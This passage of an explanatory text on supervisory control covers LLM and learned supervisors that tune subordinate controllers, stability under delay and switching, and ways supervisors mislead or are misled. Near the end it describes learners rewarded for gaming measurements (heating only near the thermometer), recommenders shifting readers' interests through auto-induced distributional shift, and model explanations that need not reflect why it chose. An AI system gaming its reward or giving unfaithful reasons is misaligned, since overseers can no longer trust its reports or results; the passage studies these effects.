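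Every three minutes, a program writes the recent flow, speed and occupancy at each ramp into a prompt, along with forecasts, their reliability and any incidents. The prompt also describes what the roles do and includes advice on when to use them. The first line of the model's answer must name one role for each ramp. A parser checks this line, discards the explanation that follows and looks up the values of δ. If the line is invalid, the previous roles stay in force for another three minutes.

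For the power plant, the model chooses "conservative", "balanced" or "proactive" for each of the four resources every half hour. A lower-level optimiser plans with these choices and replans every five minutes. For solar power, the choice sets whether the optimiser counts on 65%, 75% or 90% of the forecast output. For the chargers, it changes the penalty for leaving cars undercharged. The optimiser always respects the devices' physical limits, but it may exceed the contracted limit on grid power if it accepts a penalty.

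The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, an open language model that is small by current standards, and trained it on the results of its own decisions. Each training example begins at a saved moment in the simulation. The model proposes eight answers, and the simulator tries each one from the same state with the same future traffic. After three minutes, a frozen copy of the model takes over and chooses roles for the next nine. The score R is the number of vehicles that leave the road during the full 12 minutes. Each answer is then compared with the other seven:

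A = (R − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more likely and the others less likely, using the same clipping as PPO. The group's average score replaces PPO's critic. For the power plant, the score is the negative of the operating cost over two hours.

The study tested each method on 300 new scenarios per system, in more detailed simulators than those used for training. The improvements below are relative to a fixed feedback controller for traffic and an optimiser with fixed settings for the power plant.

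| Supervisor | More traffic | Lower power cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed roles found | 1.45% | −0.31% |
| Neural network trained with PPO | 3.46% | 1.92% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | −2.06% | −7.91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt only | 0.43% | −2.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only | 0.13% | −3.36% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 6.62% | 4.37% |

Among these models, training clearly mattered more than size. Newer models have since replaced both of the larger ones in the table, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a prompt alone could achieve now. Part of the difference came from format errors. The untrained Qwen model gave an invalid answer in 4.7% of traffic decisions, compared with 0.03% after training.

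The 6.62% gain over the fixed traffic controller overstates the benefit of using a language model, because the fixed controller received no forecasts. When the researchers retrained the language model on current measurements alone, the gains fell to 2.51% for traffic and 0.45% for power. The network trained with PPO is a fairer comparison because it received the same information in numerical form and chose among the same roles. The language model outperformed it by 3.06% for traffic and 2.49% for power.

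Much of that lead came from the way training scored each decision. When the score covered only the period when a decision was in force, the language model beat the network by about 1.2% for traffic and roughly matched it for power. A longer evaluation exposes choices that help now but cause trouble later. It also uses four times as much simulation, so the researchers gave the short evaluation four times as many examples to test whether the extra computing explained the improvement. The extra examples recovered only about a quarter of the longer evaluation's benefit for traffic and a third for power.

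The trained model made no detectable difference in scenarios where the weather was so hot that the air conditioning had to run almost constantly. The estimated saving was 0.3%, and the uncertainty range included zero. The optimiser had almost nothing to rearrange, whatever settings it received.

### When both controllers learn

Suppose that the subordinate is also a neural network. Its settings θ might include its learning rate or the weights in its reward. Its network weights w change as it learns. The supervisor's task is then an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

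choose θ to maximise F(w\*(θ)), where w\*(θ) is the w that maximises G(w, θ)

G is the subordinate's goal and F is the supervisor's. For example, G could be the reward during training and F could be performance on a separate test. Solving this problem exactly would mean training the subordinate from scratch for every θ. In practice, the supervisor changes θ while w is still changing.

This creates a moving target for both learners. Take a learned heating controller that estimates how many watts a room loses per degree. After each measurement m, it updates its estimate:

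w ← w + θ·(m − w)

The true value is constant, and each measurement has a random error of typically 5 watts per degree. At first the estimate is off by 20, and one step with a learning rate of 0.5 typically cuts this error to about 10, while a rate of 0.1 only cuts it to 18. Once the error has fallen to 2, a step with a rate of 0.5 typically raises it to 2.7, while a rate of 0.1 lowers it to 1.9. A supervisor that learned from the early trials that 0.5 was best will now make the estimate worse, even though neither the room nor the sensor has changed.

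The subordinate has the reverse problem. If the supervisor changes how much discomfort counts against the heating bill, the policy the subordinate has been learning may no longer be the best one. For either controller, the same action can bring a different reward next week because the other has learned something since. Each controller's past experience can therefore become misleading, because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed.

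Most experiments in which both levels learn come from machine-learning research, where the subordinate plays a game or trains on a dataset instead of controlling a physical plant. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which runs many learners at once with different settings. At intervals, a learner that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of one that is doing well, then changes the settings slightly at random. Because it copies the weights too, the new settings start from the stage of learning at which they proved useful. The method needs no gradient, but it needs many copies of the subordinate, which is easy with a computer game and usually impossible with a distillation column.

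A meta-gradient method needs only one learner. It calculates how a small change in θ would have altered the latest update of w, and whether that would have improved the next result. In the heating example, suppose the estimate is 100, the first measurement is 110 and the learning rate is 0.2, so the new estimate is 102. The effect of the learning rate on F, here minus the squared error against the next measurement m₂, is

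dF/dθ = 2·(m₂ − 102)·(110 − 100)

If m₂ is 112, this is positive, and the supervisor raises the rate because a bigger step would have come closer. If m₂ is 92, this is negative, and the supervisor lowers the rate. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used this approach to adjust settings such as the discount factor γ while programs learned to play Atari games. But the calculation measures only short-term effects, so it can lead the supervisor to choose settings that bring quick progress over those that would give a better policy in the end.

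*Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Biedenkapp, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of settings as a reinforcement-learning problem. The supervisor's state includes information about the progress of the algorithm it is tuning, which addresses the problem of the moving target. In the heating example, a supervisor given the uncertainty of the current estimate could learn to use 0.5 early and 0.1 later without the two lessons conflicting.

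The most ambitious version replaces the whole learning rule. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, trained a supervising network that reads a subordinate's recent predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets for the subordinate to learn towards. They trained it with meta-gradients across many subordinates and games. The resulting rule outperformed existing rules on the Atari benchmark and also did well on benchmarks not used in its training. Once such a rule is finished, its designers can freeze it so that the supervisor stays fixed while the subordinate learns.

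Freezing or slowing one part is a common remedy even within a single learner. In Lakhani and colleagues' tuner, the critic learns from targets that depend on its own predictions, so the targets shift as it learns. To slow that shift, the program calculates the targets with a separate copy of the critic, which moves only 0.1% of the way towards the current one at each update. The traffic supervisor's training uses a frozen copy of the language model for a similar reason, and refreshes it after every update. Neither remedy guarantees that the combined system will settle.

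### Choosing between them

| | Table of gains | RL tuner | Language model | Learned supervisor and subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A model or test for each stored condition | 10 to several thousand episodes in the studies above | 150 training scenarios and about 310,000 generated decisions per system | Many parallel learners, or one long training run |
| Speed of a decision | Almost immediate | Almost immediate after training | 0.4 to 1.6 seconds in the 2026 study | From one extra gradient calculation to a whole round of training |
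| Can a person read the rule? | Yes | The gains, but usually not the network that chose them | The prompt and the chosen roles, but not the weights | A log of settings, but not a learned update rule |
| Outside the training range | Predictable, but may be wrong | Uncertain, though clipping can bound the output | Uncertain, though a fixed menu bounds the output | Uncertain at both levels |

The language model is the slowest to decide, but a supervisor's speed is a problem only if the right setting changes before the answer arrives. The delay hardly matters when decisions are three or thirty minutes apart, though it would matter a great deal for a pendulum.

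The language model lost less performance in unfamiliar conditions than the methods it was compared with. Its traffic throughput was 4.9% lower in scenarios with noisier demand and worse forecasts than in ordinary ones, while the other methods lost between 8.1% and 11.9%. When moved from the simple simulator to the detailed one, it lost 3.8%, compared with 4.3% for the fixed feedback controller and 10.1% for a network that operated the gates directly, which had performed best of all in the simulator where it trained. Some constants in the traffic model had already been fitted to the detailed simulator, so this was not a test on a completely unknown road. The results suggest that a supervisor choosing among a few tested behaviours transfers better than one that learns every action, probably because the subordinate controller still reacts to current conditions.

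A supervisor's output can be readable even when the rule that produced it isn't. The traffic model gives reasons for its choice of roles, and the prompt requires the reasons to agree with the roles. But the reward doesn't score the reasons, because the parser discards them before the simulator runs. An operator could therefore read a sensible explanation that had little to do with why the model chose those roles. The roles themselves are easier to check, because each has a known effect on δ.

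If a learned supervisor has only a few inputs, engineers can make its behaviour readable. Van Niekerk and colleagues found that after training on the linear models, their network worked much like a look-up table, giving almost the same six settings at each of three operating points. The largest difference was about 2%. An engineer could compute such a network's settings across the whole operating range, inspect them and install them as an ordinary gain schedule. The supervisor would then stop learning, but further learning seems to offer little benefit for this mill.

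## Why two stable loops can become unstable together

A control loop is stable if a deviation from its resting value dies away. An engineer can check this for a subordinate controller by fixing its settings and disturbing the plant. The engineer can check a supervisor by testing whether it finds good settings for a plant that has settled. A pair of controllers can pass both checks and still make the plant swing more and more widely, because neither check covers late measurements or the period just after a setting changes.

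Almost all of the theory below comes from work on conventional controllers. Much of it also applies to a learned supervisor, because the plant's response depends on which settings arrive and when, not on how the supervisor chose them. It is harder to apply to a subordinate that is itself learning, because the theory assumes that the loop behaves the same way each time a given setting returns.

### A gain learned without the delay

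Take a plant whose deviation x from its target grows by 20% at each step if nothing acts on it. The subordinate pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with gain k:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − k·x(t)

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k, so the loop is stable for any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2. Suppose a supervisor trains on a simulation of this plant and learns to set k = 1.5. In the simulation, a deviation of 1 becomes −0.3, then 0.09, then about −0.03, which is good control.

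On the real plant, the measurement reaches the controller one step late:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Trying a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − 1.2z + k = 0. For gains above 0.36, the two solutions for z are complex numbers, so the deviation oscillates. Their product is k, so each has size √k, and the oscillation shrinks only if k is below 1. The stable range is now 0.2 to 1. With k = 1.5, the oscillation grows by about 22% per step. If the deviation has been 1 for two steps, the next values are −0.3, −1.9, −1.8, 0.7, 3.5, 3.2, −1.4 and −6.4.

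Even 1.2, the ideal gain in the simulation, fails to stabilise the real plant. Limiting the supervisor to a permitted range wouldn't help if the engineer calculated the range from the same simulation, because the range would be 0.2 to 2.2 and 1.5 is well inside it. With a delay of two steps, the upper limit drops to about 0.57, and with five steps, no fixed gain stabilises the plant.

This is a strong reason for keeping a language model out of the inner loop. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) points out that when a model is in the feedback loop, the whole system's delay is at least as long as the model's. If the plant above took ten steps a second, a model that needed half a second to answer would add five steps of delay, which is too many. In that paper's design, the model chooses a configuration once per request, and a fast deterministic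 controller uses it to act at every step. The controller then has fresh measurements, and the model's slowness delays only the choice of settings.

### Switching between two stable settings

In the second example there is no delay, and both settings are good. The plant has two deviations, a and b, and the supervisor can choose between two sets of gains. In matrix form, the loop follows A1 = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] under the first set and A2 = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]] under the second. Written out, the first set gives

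da/dt = −0.1·a + b and db/dt = −10·a − 0.1·b

and the second gives

da/dt = −0.1·a + 10·b and db/dt = −a − 0.1·b

If the supervisor leaves either set in place, the deviations spiral in to zero, circling about once every two seconds and shrinking by about 10% per second. Under the first set, the spiral follows an ellipse that stretches √10 (about 3.2) times as far in the b direction as in the a direction. Under the second set, the ellipse stretches the other way.

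Suppose the state starts at a = 1 and b = 0 under the first set. After a quarter of a turn, which takes half a second, a is zero and b is −3.0. If the supervisor then switches to the second set, the next quarter turn brings b to zero and a to −9.1. The supervisor switches back, and half a second later b is 27. After one full turn, the deviation is 82 times its original size. It grows because each set moves the state along the long side of its ellipse, and the supervisor switches sets before the state can come back.

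This can happen even if the supervisor ignores the state and alternates between the two settings on a timer. If it switches every quarter turn, about 0.497 seconds, almost any starting deviation grows. If it switches every half turn, about 0.993 seconds, every deviation shrinks exactly as if the setting had never changed. If it instead switches at the axes in the opposite order, the deviation falls by 70% every half second, much faster than under either setting alone. Whether switching between the same two settings improves control or destabilizes the system therefore depends on the timing.

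Such examples are well known in control theory. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* uses a similar rule, which switches according to where the state is, and credits the idea to a 1998 paper by Michael Branicky. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes two-dimensional systems in which every available setting and every fixed blend of them is stable, yet some repeating pattern of switches is unstable. The two settings above have this property. The paper's own result is that some systems are stable under every repeating pattern but unstable under some irregular one. An engineer who tried every setting and every repeating pattern could therefore still miss a sequence that makes the system unstable.

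One way to rule out dangerous sequences is to find a common Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of deviation that falls under every setting. If one exists, the supervisor can switch arbitrarily often without making the system unstable. For the delay-free plant from the first example, the size of x is such a function as long as every permitted gain keeps 1.2 − k safely between −1 and 1. The two-setting plant has none, since a common function would make the growth above impossible. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, reviews the methods for finding these functions. It also covers the limits of any such method, since determining whether a switched system is stable can, in general, be intractable or even undecidable.

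### Dwell time

If no common Lyapunov function exists, the supervisor can wait between changes. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) gives the intuition that each switch adds energy, which a stable loop dissipates given enough time. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced a way to account for this energy using a separate Lyapunov function for each setting.

For the example above, the required wait takes two lines to derive. While one setting is in force for τ seconds, the shape of its ellipse can enlarge the deviation by a factor of at most √10, and the damping multiplies it by e^(−0.1τ). The deviation is sure to be smaller at the end than at the beginning if

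√10·e^(−0.1τ) < 1, which means τ > 10·ln √10 ≈ 11.5 seconds

This minimum wait is called the dwell time. Rules of this kind often require a much longer wait than necessary, but this one is close to the true limit. If the supervisor alternates every 11.42 seconds (23 quarter turns), the worst starting deviation still grows by about 0.9% with each switch.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of changes, even bad ones, as long as the supervisor waits the required time between them, but control can still be poor. If a disturbance arrives just after a change, the supervisor cannot respond for up to 11.5 seconds, even if the right setting is obvious. An emergency return to a safe setting also counts as a change.

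Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the limit can be looser. They allow at most

N₀ + T/τ

changes in any period of length T. Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, is a small allowance for changes in quick succession. For any finite set of stable linear loops, some value of τ is long enough whatever the allowance. In the example, an average slightly above 11.5 seconds is enough. With N₀ = 5 the supervisor could respond to an emergency with several changes at once, but five changes at the worst moments would enlarge the deviation about 250 times before it began to shrink. The mathematics counts that as stable, while the plant might not survive it.

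A dwell time that guarantees stability as a strict minimum between switches also may not guarantee it as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

For nonlinear plants, a fixed wait between changes (a dwell time) may not be enough, however long it is. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, constructs loops in which a deviation decays more slowly as it gets smaller. For any dwell time, some deviations are so small that the loop has barely begun to settle when the next change comes, and the state repeats the same orbit forever. Hespanha and Morse describe a more dangerous case, in which the supervisor must leave a bad controller in place until the dwell time ends, and the state may go to infinity before then.

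Hespanha and Morse analyse hysteresis as an alternative. Their supervisor runs a model of the plant for each candidate controller and keeps a score π for each, which is a running total of squared prediction errors that gradually forgets old ones. It leaves the current controller in place until some other candidate q satisfies

(1 + h)·π(q) ≤ π(current)

With h = 0.5, for example, the current candidate's score must be at least one and a half times the rival's before the supervisor switches. There is no timer, so the supervisor can switch at once if the evidence is overwhelming. The average interval between changes is still at least ln(1 + h)/(2λm), where m is the number of candidates and λ is the rate of forgetting. For this minimum to be 11.5 seconds with two candidates and h = 0.5, λ has to be about 0.009 per second, so a squared error keeps half its weight after 39 seconds. This long memory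 replaces a fixed wait, but it also slows the supervisor's reaction to a real change in the plant. The proof that everything stays bounded assumes a linear plant that matches one of the models on the list.

When delay and switching occur together, both need limits. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* proves that linear systems are stable if the delays stay below an upper bound and the average dwell time above a lower one.

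A language model's response time limits how often it can switch settings, but this limit is unrelated to the dwell time that the plant requires. A model that answers in half a second could switch the two-setting plant at almost exactly the worst rate. Faster models can switch more often, so the interface should enforce its own dwell time.

### A supervisor that chases its own effect

In the first two examples, the supervisor's choices didn't depend on the effects of its earlier ones. Now suppose it is correcting an error that it can measure. A heating controller's thermometer is next to the heater and reads 3 °C too high. The controller holds this reading at its setpoint, so with a setpoint of 20 °C the middle of the room is at 17 °C. The supervisor has an accurate thermometer in the middle of the room. Every ten minutes, it raises the setpoint by any remaining shortfall or lowers it by any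 excess. A new setpoint has no effect on the middle of the room after ten minutes and its full effect after twenty.

| Minutes | Middle of the room (°C) | New setpoint (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 23 |
| 10 | 17 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 30 | 23 | 23 |
| 40 | 23 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 17 | 23 |

The first correction was exactly right, but after ten minutes the supervisor measures no improvement and repeats it. At twenty minutes the room is at 20 °C, so the supervisor leaves the setpoint at 26 °C, and the second correction then overheats the room. The cycle repeats every hour indefinitely, although the subordinate holds its own reading at whatever setpoint it receives.

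If the supervisor waited twenty minutes between changes, a single change would solve the problem. Correcting half the error every ten minutes would also work, because the room would overshoot by less than a degree and then settle. If the supervisor instead corrected one and a half times the error, the swings would grow by 22% at each turn, as they did with a gain of 1.5 in the first example. The mathematics is almost the same because the supervisor is also a feedback controller with a delay.

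A supervisor can also end up at the wrong answer without going unstable. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, simulate a plant that follows its input u with some overshoot:

y″ + 2y′ + 25(y − u) = 0

When the plant is at rest, y equals u, so u acts as a setpoint. The outer loop adjusts u to minimise a cost of (y² − 1)², which has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1. It does this by gradient descent, moving u downhill at a speed set by ε:

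u′ = −4ε·y·(y² − 1)

If the plant responded instantly, u would go to 1 from the chosen starting point. With the real plant, u goes to 1, goes to −1 or diverges, depending on ε. When the outer loop is fast enough, the plant's overshoot carries y past zero, where the slope leads to the other minimum.

A standard stability test shows that, for small deviations from the minimum, the combined loop is stable only if ε is below 0.25. At that value, the outer loop would remove most of an error in about half a second if the plant responded instantly, but the plant's own oscillations take about one second to die down to the same extent. Reducing ε to 0.025, a tenth of the limit, gives a wider stability margin, but the outer loop would then take five seconds, and the system finds its optimum much more slowly.

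### Time-scale separation

The general remedy, called time-scale separation, is to make the supervisor so slow that the plant has nearly settled whenever the supervisor measures it. Unlike dwell time, it can apply to a supervisor that changes a setting continuously, as long as the setting moves only a little while the plant is settling.

Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, worked out how slow is slow enough for a supervisor that uses gradient descent. They measure how far the plant is from rest with a Lyapunov function, and their condition, with one letter changed, is

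ε < γ/(ζ·M)

Here γ describes how quickly that function falls while the setting stays fixed, ζ how much it can rise when the setting changes, and M how strongly an unsettled plant distorts the supervisor's estimate of the downhill direction. The supervisor can run faster if the plant settles quickly, but has to run slower if its response to temporary movements is strong.

If the condition holds, the settings converge to points where the slope of the cost is zero. When the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the cost has a single valley, such a point is the best possible setting. The guarantee requires the plant to settle exponentially under every fixed setting, at a rate with a known minimum. If any permitted setting makes the inner loop unstable, slowing the supervisor won't restore the guarantee.

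The condition guarantees stability but can be much stricter than necessary. Hauswirth and colleagues tested it on two random linear plants, each with 20 internal variables and five inputs. One became unstable when ε was more than 10 times the calculated limit, and the other at more than 290 times the limit. In the second case, a designer who followed the formula strictly would have made the supervisor hundreds of times slower than stability required. Running close to the true limit also works badly. At 200 times the calculated limit, the second system was stable but converged far more slowly than the outer loop would have with a plant that responded instantly. Because performance declines gradually, lengthening settling times can warn an operator before the loop fails.

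The same analysis rules out some optimisers as supervisors even though they converge reliably on a computer. Accelerated gradient descent, a popular way to speed up optimisation, behaves like a controller whose gain grows without limit as it runs. Hauswirth and colleagues find that, as a result, it generally doesn't settle when connected to a physical plant.

Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, list the costs of going slowly: longer settling times, poorer control during changes, and a weak response when costs or disturbances vary. They show that some pairs don't need the separation at all. In their model, each loop pulls itself towards its resting point, with strengths μ₁ for the plant and μ₂ for the supervisor, and each disturbs the other, with strengths θ₁ and θ₂. Their condition amounts to

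θ₁·θ₂ < μ₁·μ₂

If the loops' self-correction is stronger than their effect on each other, the pair is stable at any supervisor speed. The thermometer supervisor has no self-correction, because it moves the setpoint only in response to the room. A designer can add self-correction by penalising settings that are far from a default. This allows fast changes, but the system then settles somewhere other than the true optimum.

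When the subordinate is also learning, the supervisor may have to wait for both the plant and the learning to settle, which would mean separating three rates instead of two. For example, in the learned heating controller of the previous section, a learning rate that looked best in the first few updates became harmful later. None of the theorems above covers a subordinate that is still learning.

### A language model as an unreliable network

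Controllers often exchange measurements and commands over networks that delay messages, lose them or round off their numbers. Engineers have studied these effects for decades. Du and Chan observe that a language-model supervisor has much the same faults, so engineers can reuse the existing analysis.

| Feature of the language model | Network fault | Effect on the settings |
|---|---|---|
| It takes time to answer | Delay | The new settings rest on old measurements |
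| A call fails or times out | Lost packet | The old settings stay in force |
| It writes numbers as tokens | Quantisation, or rounding | The settings can take only certain values |
| It gives a plausible but wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | The settings differ from the ideal ones |

The first three faults are fairly easy to describe in advance, because an engineer can time the calls, count the failures and list the possible values. In the traffic study from the previous section, the model could choose only 0.04, 0.10 or 0.20 for the width of a gate's band, so if the ideal value were 0.07, the closest choice would be off by 0.03. Rounding may also make a supervisor keep switching between two permitted values when its ideal setting lies between them.

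Du and Chan treat wrong answers separately from lost ones, because a wrong answer puts false information into the loop whereas a failed call only withholds new information. They write the settings that the model chooses as

θ = θ\* + δ

where θ\* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. L, introduced earlier, limits how strongly a change in the settings can affect the subordinate's command κ, so the resulting change in the command, Δκ, satisfies

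‖Δκ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖

The double bars stand for size. The argument then relies on input-to-state stability (ISS), a property that *Stability and stabilization* puts in plain terms: wherever the system starts, small disturbances must eventually leave it with a small deviation. Formally, an ISS system satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The β term fades with time, and the γ term depends only on how large the disturbance has been. A system can be stable without disturbances and still not satisfy this bound. The same paper gives an example that returns to rest from any starting state when undisturbed, but goes to infinity in a finite time under a constant disturbance of 1.

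Du and Chan combine these pieces into a stability template. If the loop with ideal settings is ISS and the model's errors are bounded with known probability, the whole system should stay within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. The assumptions have to be proved separately for each application.

Du and Chan concede that nobody can yet bound δ in general. A language model's stated probabilities may be as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so they don't reveal its error rate. Even if each call is known to have only a 1% chance of an error too large for the loop, a supervisor that acts every three minutes will make about five such errors a day. Clipping the settings to a permitted range guarantees a bound on δ, but the range still has to be narrow enough for the plant.

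### Why the template fails for gains

The template works well for setpoints. In the first example, with no delay and a gain of 1, each step leaves one fifth of the plant's deviation. If the supervisor sets the setpoint wrong by δ, the controller pushes by an extra δ at every step, regardless of the plant's state. The plant then settles 1.25·δ away from its target, so setpoint errors of up to 0.4 can hold it at most 0.5 away.

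For gains, as the heat pump showed earlier, there is no fixed L. An error of δ in the gain changes the push by −δ·x, so the deviation follows

x(t+1) = (0.2 − δ)·x(t)

If δ is −0.9, the gain is 0.1 and the deviation grows by 10% at every step. The gain error stays constant, but the disturbance it causes grows with x. The loop with ideal settings withstands any bounded disturbance, as the template requires, but a gain error doesn't produce a bounded disturbance.

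Mathematicians call such systems bilinear, because the state and the disturbance appear multiplied together. *Integral input-to-state stability of unbounded bilinear control systems* (2018) notes that they arise naturally when a disturbance multiplies the signal in a feedback loop. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) points out that most of them aren't ISS and gives a one-line example:

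dx/dt = −x + x·u

The state decays to zero when u = 0 but grows exponentially when u is held at 2, even though that disturbance is bounded.

The example does have a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, which limits the harm based on the disturbance's total over time. If u is 2 for three seconds and then returns to zero, the state grows by a factor of about 20 and then decays. If u is 2 for thirty seconds, the state grows by a factor of about ten trillion. The duration of an error in a gain can therefore matter as much as its size, whereas for a setpoint only the size of the largest error matters.

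This makes a failed call more serious than the network analogy suggests. If the last call set a destabilising gain and the next one times out, the deviation keeps growing exponentially for another interval. A long dwell time protects the plant from rapid switching, but it also keeps a bad gain in place for longer.

Small gain errors are harmless in these examples. In the one-line system, the state decays for any u that stays below 0.5, and in the first plant it decays for any gain that stays between 0.3 and 2.1, if there is no delay. A template for gains must therefore start with a range that is safe under every permitted sequence of changes, which requires either a common Lyapunov function or a dwell time. Du and Chan acknowledge that researchers have hardly analysed stability when a language model switches a physical system between modes.

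Language models are already setting gains, though. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes systems in which a model observes a loop's response and repeatedly adjusts its proportional and integral gains. The paper presents this feedback as a way to reach the desired performance while keeping the loop stable. But feedback alone can't ensure stability. The thermometer supervisor also monitored the response and corrected it each time, yet the room's temperature never settled.

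The interface can reduce the damage by limiting how long a bad gain stays in use. The monitor in *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning* did this by switching back to the baseline gains. Such a monitor has to run at the speed of the inner loop, because a supervisor that acts every few minutes would detect the growth too late.

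## Wrong inputs, wrong goals and the X-15 accident

A supervisor can do harm even if both loops are stable and every setting stays within its permitted range. It may act correctly on false information, or achieve a goal that isn't quite what people wanted. The best-documented case is the 1967 accident that destroyed an X-15 rocket plane and killed its pilot, but small examples come first because the same mistakes are easier to follow in them.

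### False and misleading information

Suppose the heated room from earlier is at 19 °C with a gain of 1,900, and its supervisor cuts the gain to 400 whenever it detects an oscillation. The supervisor reads the thermometer through its own cable. Interference from a lift motor next door makes these readings swing up and down, although the room's temperature is steady. The supervisor therefore cuts the gain, and the room cools to 16 °C.

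An attacker who could reach the cable could cool the room in the same way, without touching the heater or the setpoint. Feeding in a steady signal would instead hide a real oscillation, so a dangerous gain would stay in place. Limits on the gain wouldn't stop the first attack, because 400 is an acceptable value.

A learned supervisor can also fail on accurate inputs if they are unlike its training data. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which learned policies for tuning optimisation programs failed on problems that differed from their training problems, while classical algorithms remained robust. A learned supervisor may therefore be least reliable just after the plant has changed, when the controller most needs retuning.

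The subordinate's actions also affect the measurements that the supervisor uses to judge it. Suppose the room has two heaters, one beside the thermometer and one at the far end. The subordinate learns by trial and error, and the supervisor rewards it for keeping the thermometer at 20 °C with little electricity. Running only the heater beside the thermometer uses the least electricity, so the subordinate learns to do that. The far end stays cold, but the supervisor still rates the subordinate highly because it has no measurement of the temperature there.

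*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a medical model that predicted pneumonia was less risky for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower only because doctors already treated them more aggressively. A supervisor that relaxed their treatment because of this prediction would remove what had lowered their risk.

### Wrong measures and moving goals

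A performance measure can reward the wrong thing even if every reading is accurate. Suppose a supervisor tunes an insulin pump to bring a patient's average blood glucose close to 7 millimoles per litre. One set of gains holds glucose steady at 8. Another keeps it at 3 half the time and at 11 the other half, for an average of exactly 7. The supervisor selects the second set, although a level of 3 can leave a person confused or unconscious. Minimising the average squared error would reverse the choice, because that error is 1 for the first set and 16 for the second. But squared error still penalises 3 and 11 equally, although low glucose is the more urgent danger.

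A supervisor can also come to treat a fault as normal. Suppose a cooling pump delivers 100 litres a minute, and its supervisor raises an alarm if the flow falls more than 5% below normal. To allow for the seasons, the supervisor resets normal every week to the previous week's average. If a growing blockage cuts the flow by 3% a week, the alarm never goes off, and after 20 weeks the pump delivers only 54 litres a minute. If the supervisor can set a virtual goal, it may also lower the target to match, which keeps the subordinate's error close to zero. Comparing the flow with the original 100 litres a minute would have triggered the alarm in the second week.

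### An outer loop that rewards side effects

Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding an outer loop can make a learner start to influence its own inputs. They call a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives "auto-induced distributional shift". For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by changing its audience so that their clicks become more predictable. The incentive to change the audience is hidden if doing so would raise the score but the training method gives the learner no way to discover this.

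In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so a learner that only tries to forecast them should predict zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for each then gives a total expected squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error and removes 1 from the other's, so the total falls to about 1.25.

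Ordinary gradient descent passes this test because it adjusts each prediction using only the current error, and the reduction in error comes one step later. The researchers then added population-based training, which replaces weak learners with copies of strong ones, without changing the formula for the error. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower errors when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. With large populations, learners often failed the test.

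The second test is a game that each learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 per round, and always cooperating averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, so the learner was supposed to consider only the current reward and defect. Learners almost always defected without an outer loop but often cooperated with population-based training, especially when there were many learners and copying was frequent.

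One reason is that the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period than the inner learner does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared even when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also picks up a correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, which makes its current reward higher. They found support for this in Q-learning, which has no outer loop and estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it too was supposed to count only the current reward.

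They also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, and readers who dislike the top article use the service less. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it.

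The researchers then moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner got the benefit of any side effect. This context swapping brought failures in the first two tests down to nearly normal levels, but it didn't work well for the recommender. The simulation was simple and the researchers built the shifts into it, so it is weak evidence of how strongly real readers would respond. The test results also apply only partly to supervisors, because population-based training copies a learner's weights as well as its settings, which Krueger and colleagues note gives the outer loop unusually direct control. A supervisor that changes only settings would probably find such shortcuts more slowly.

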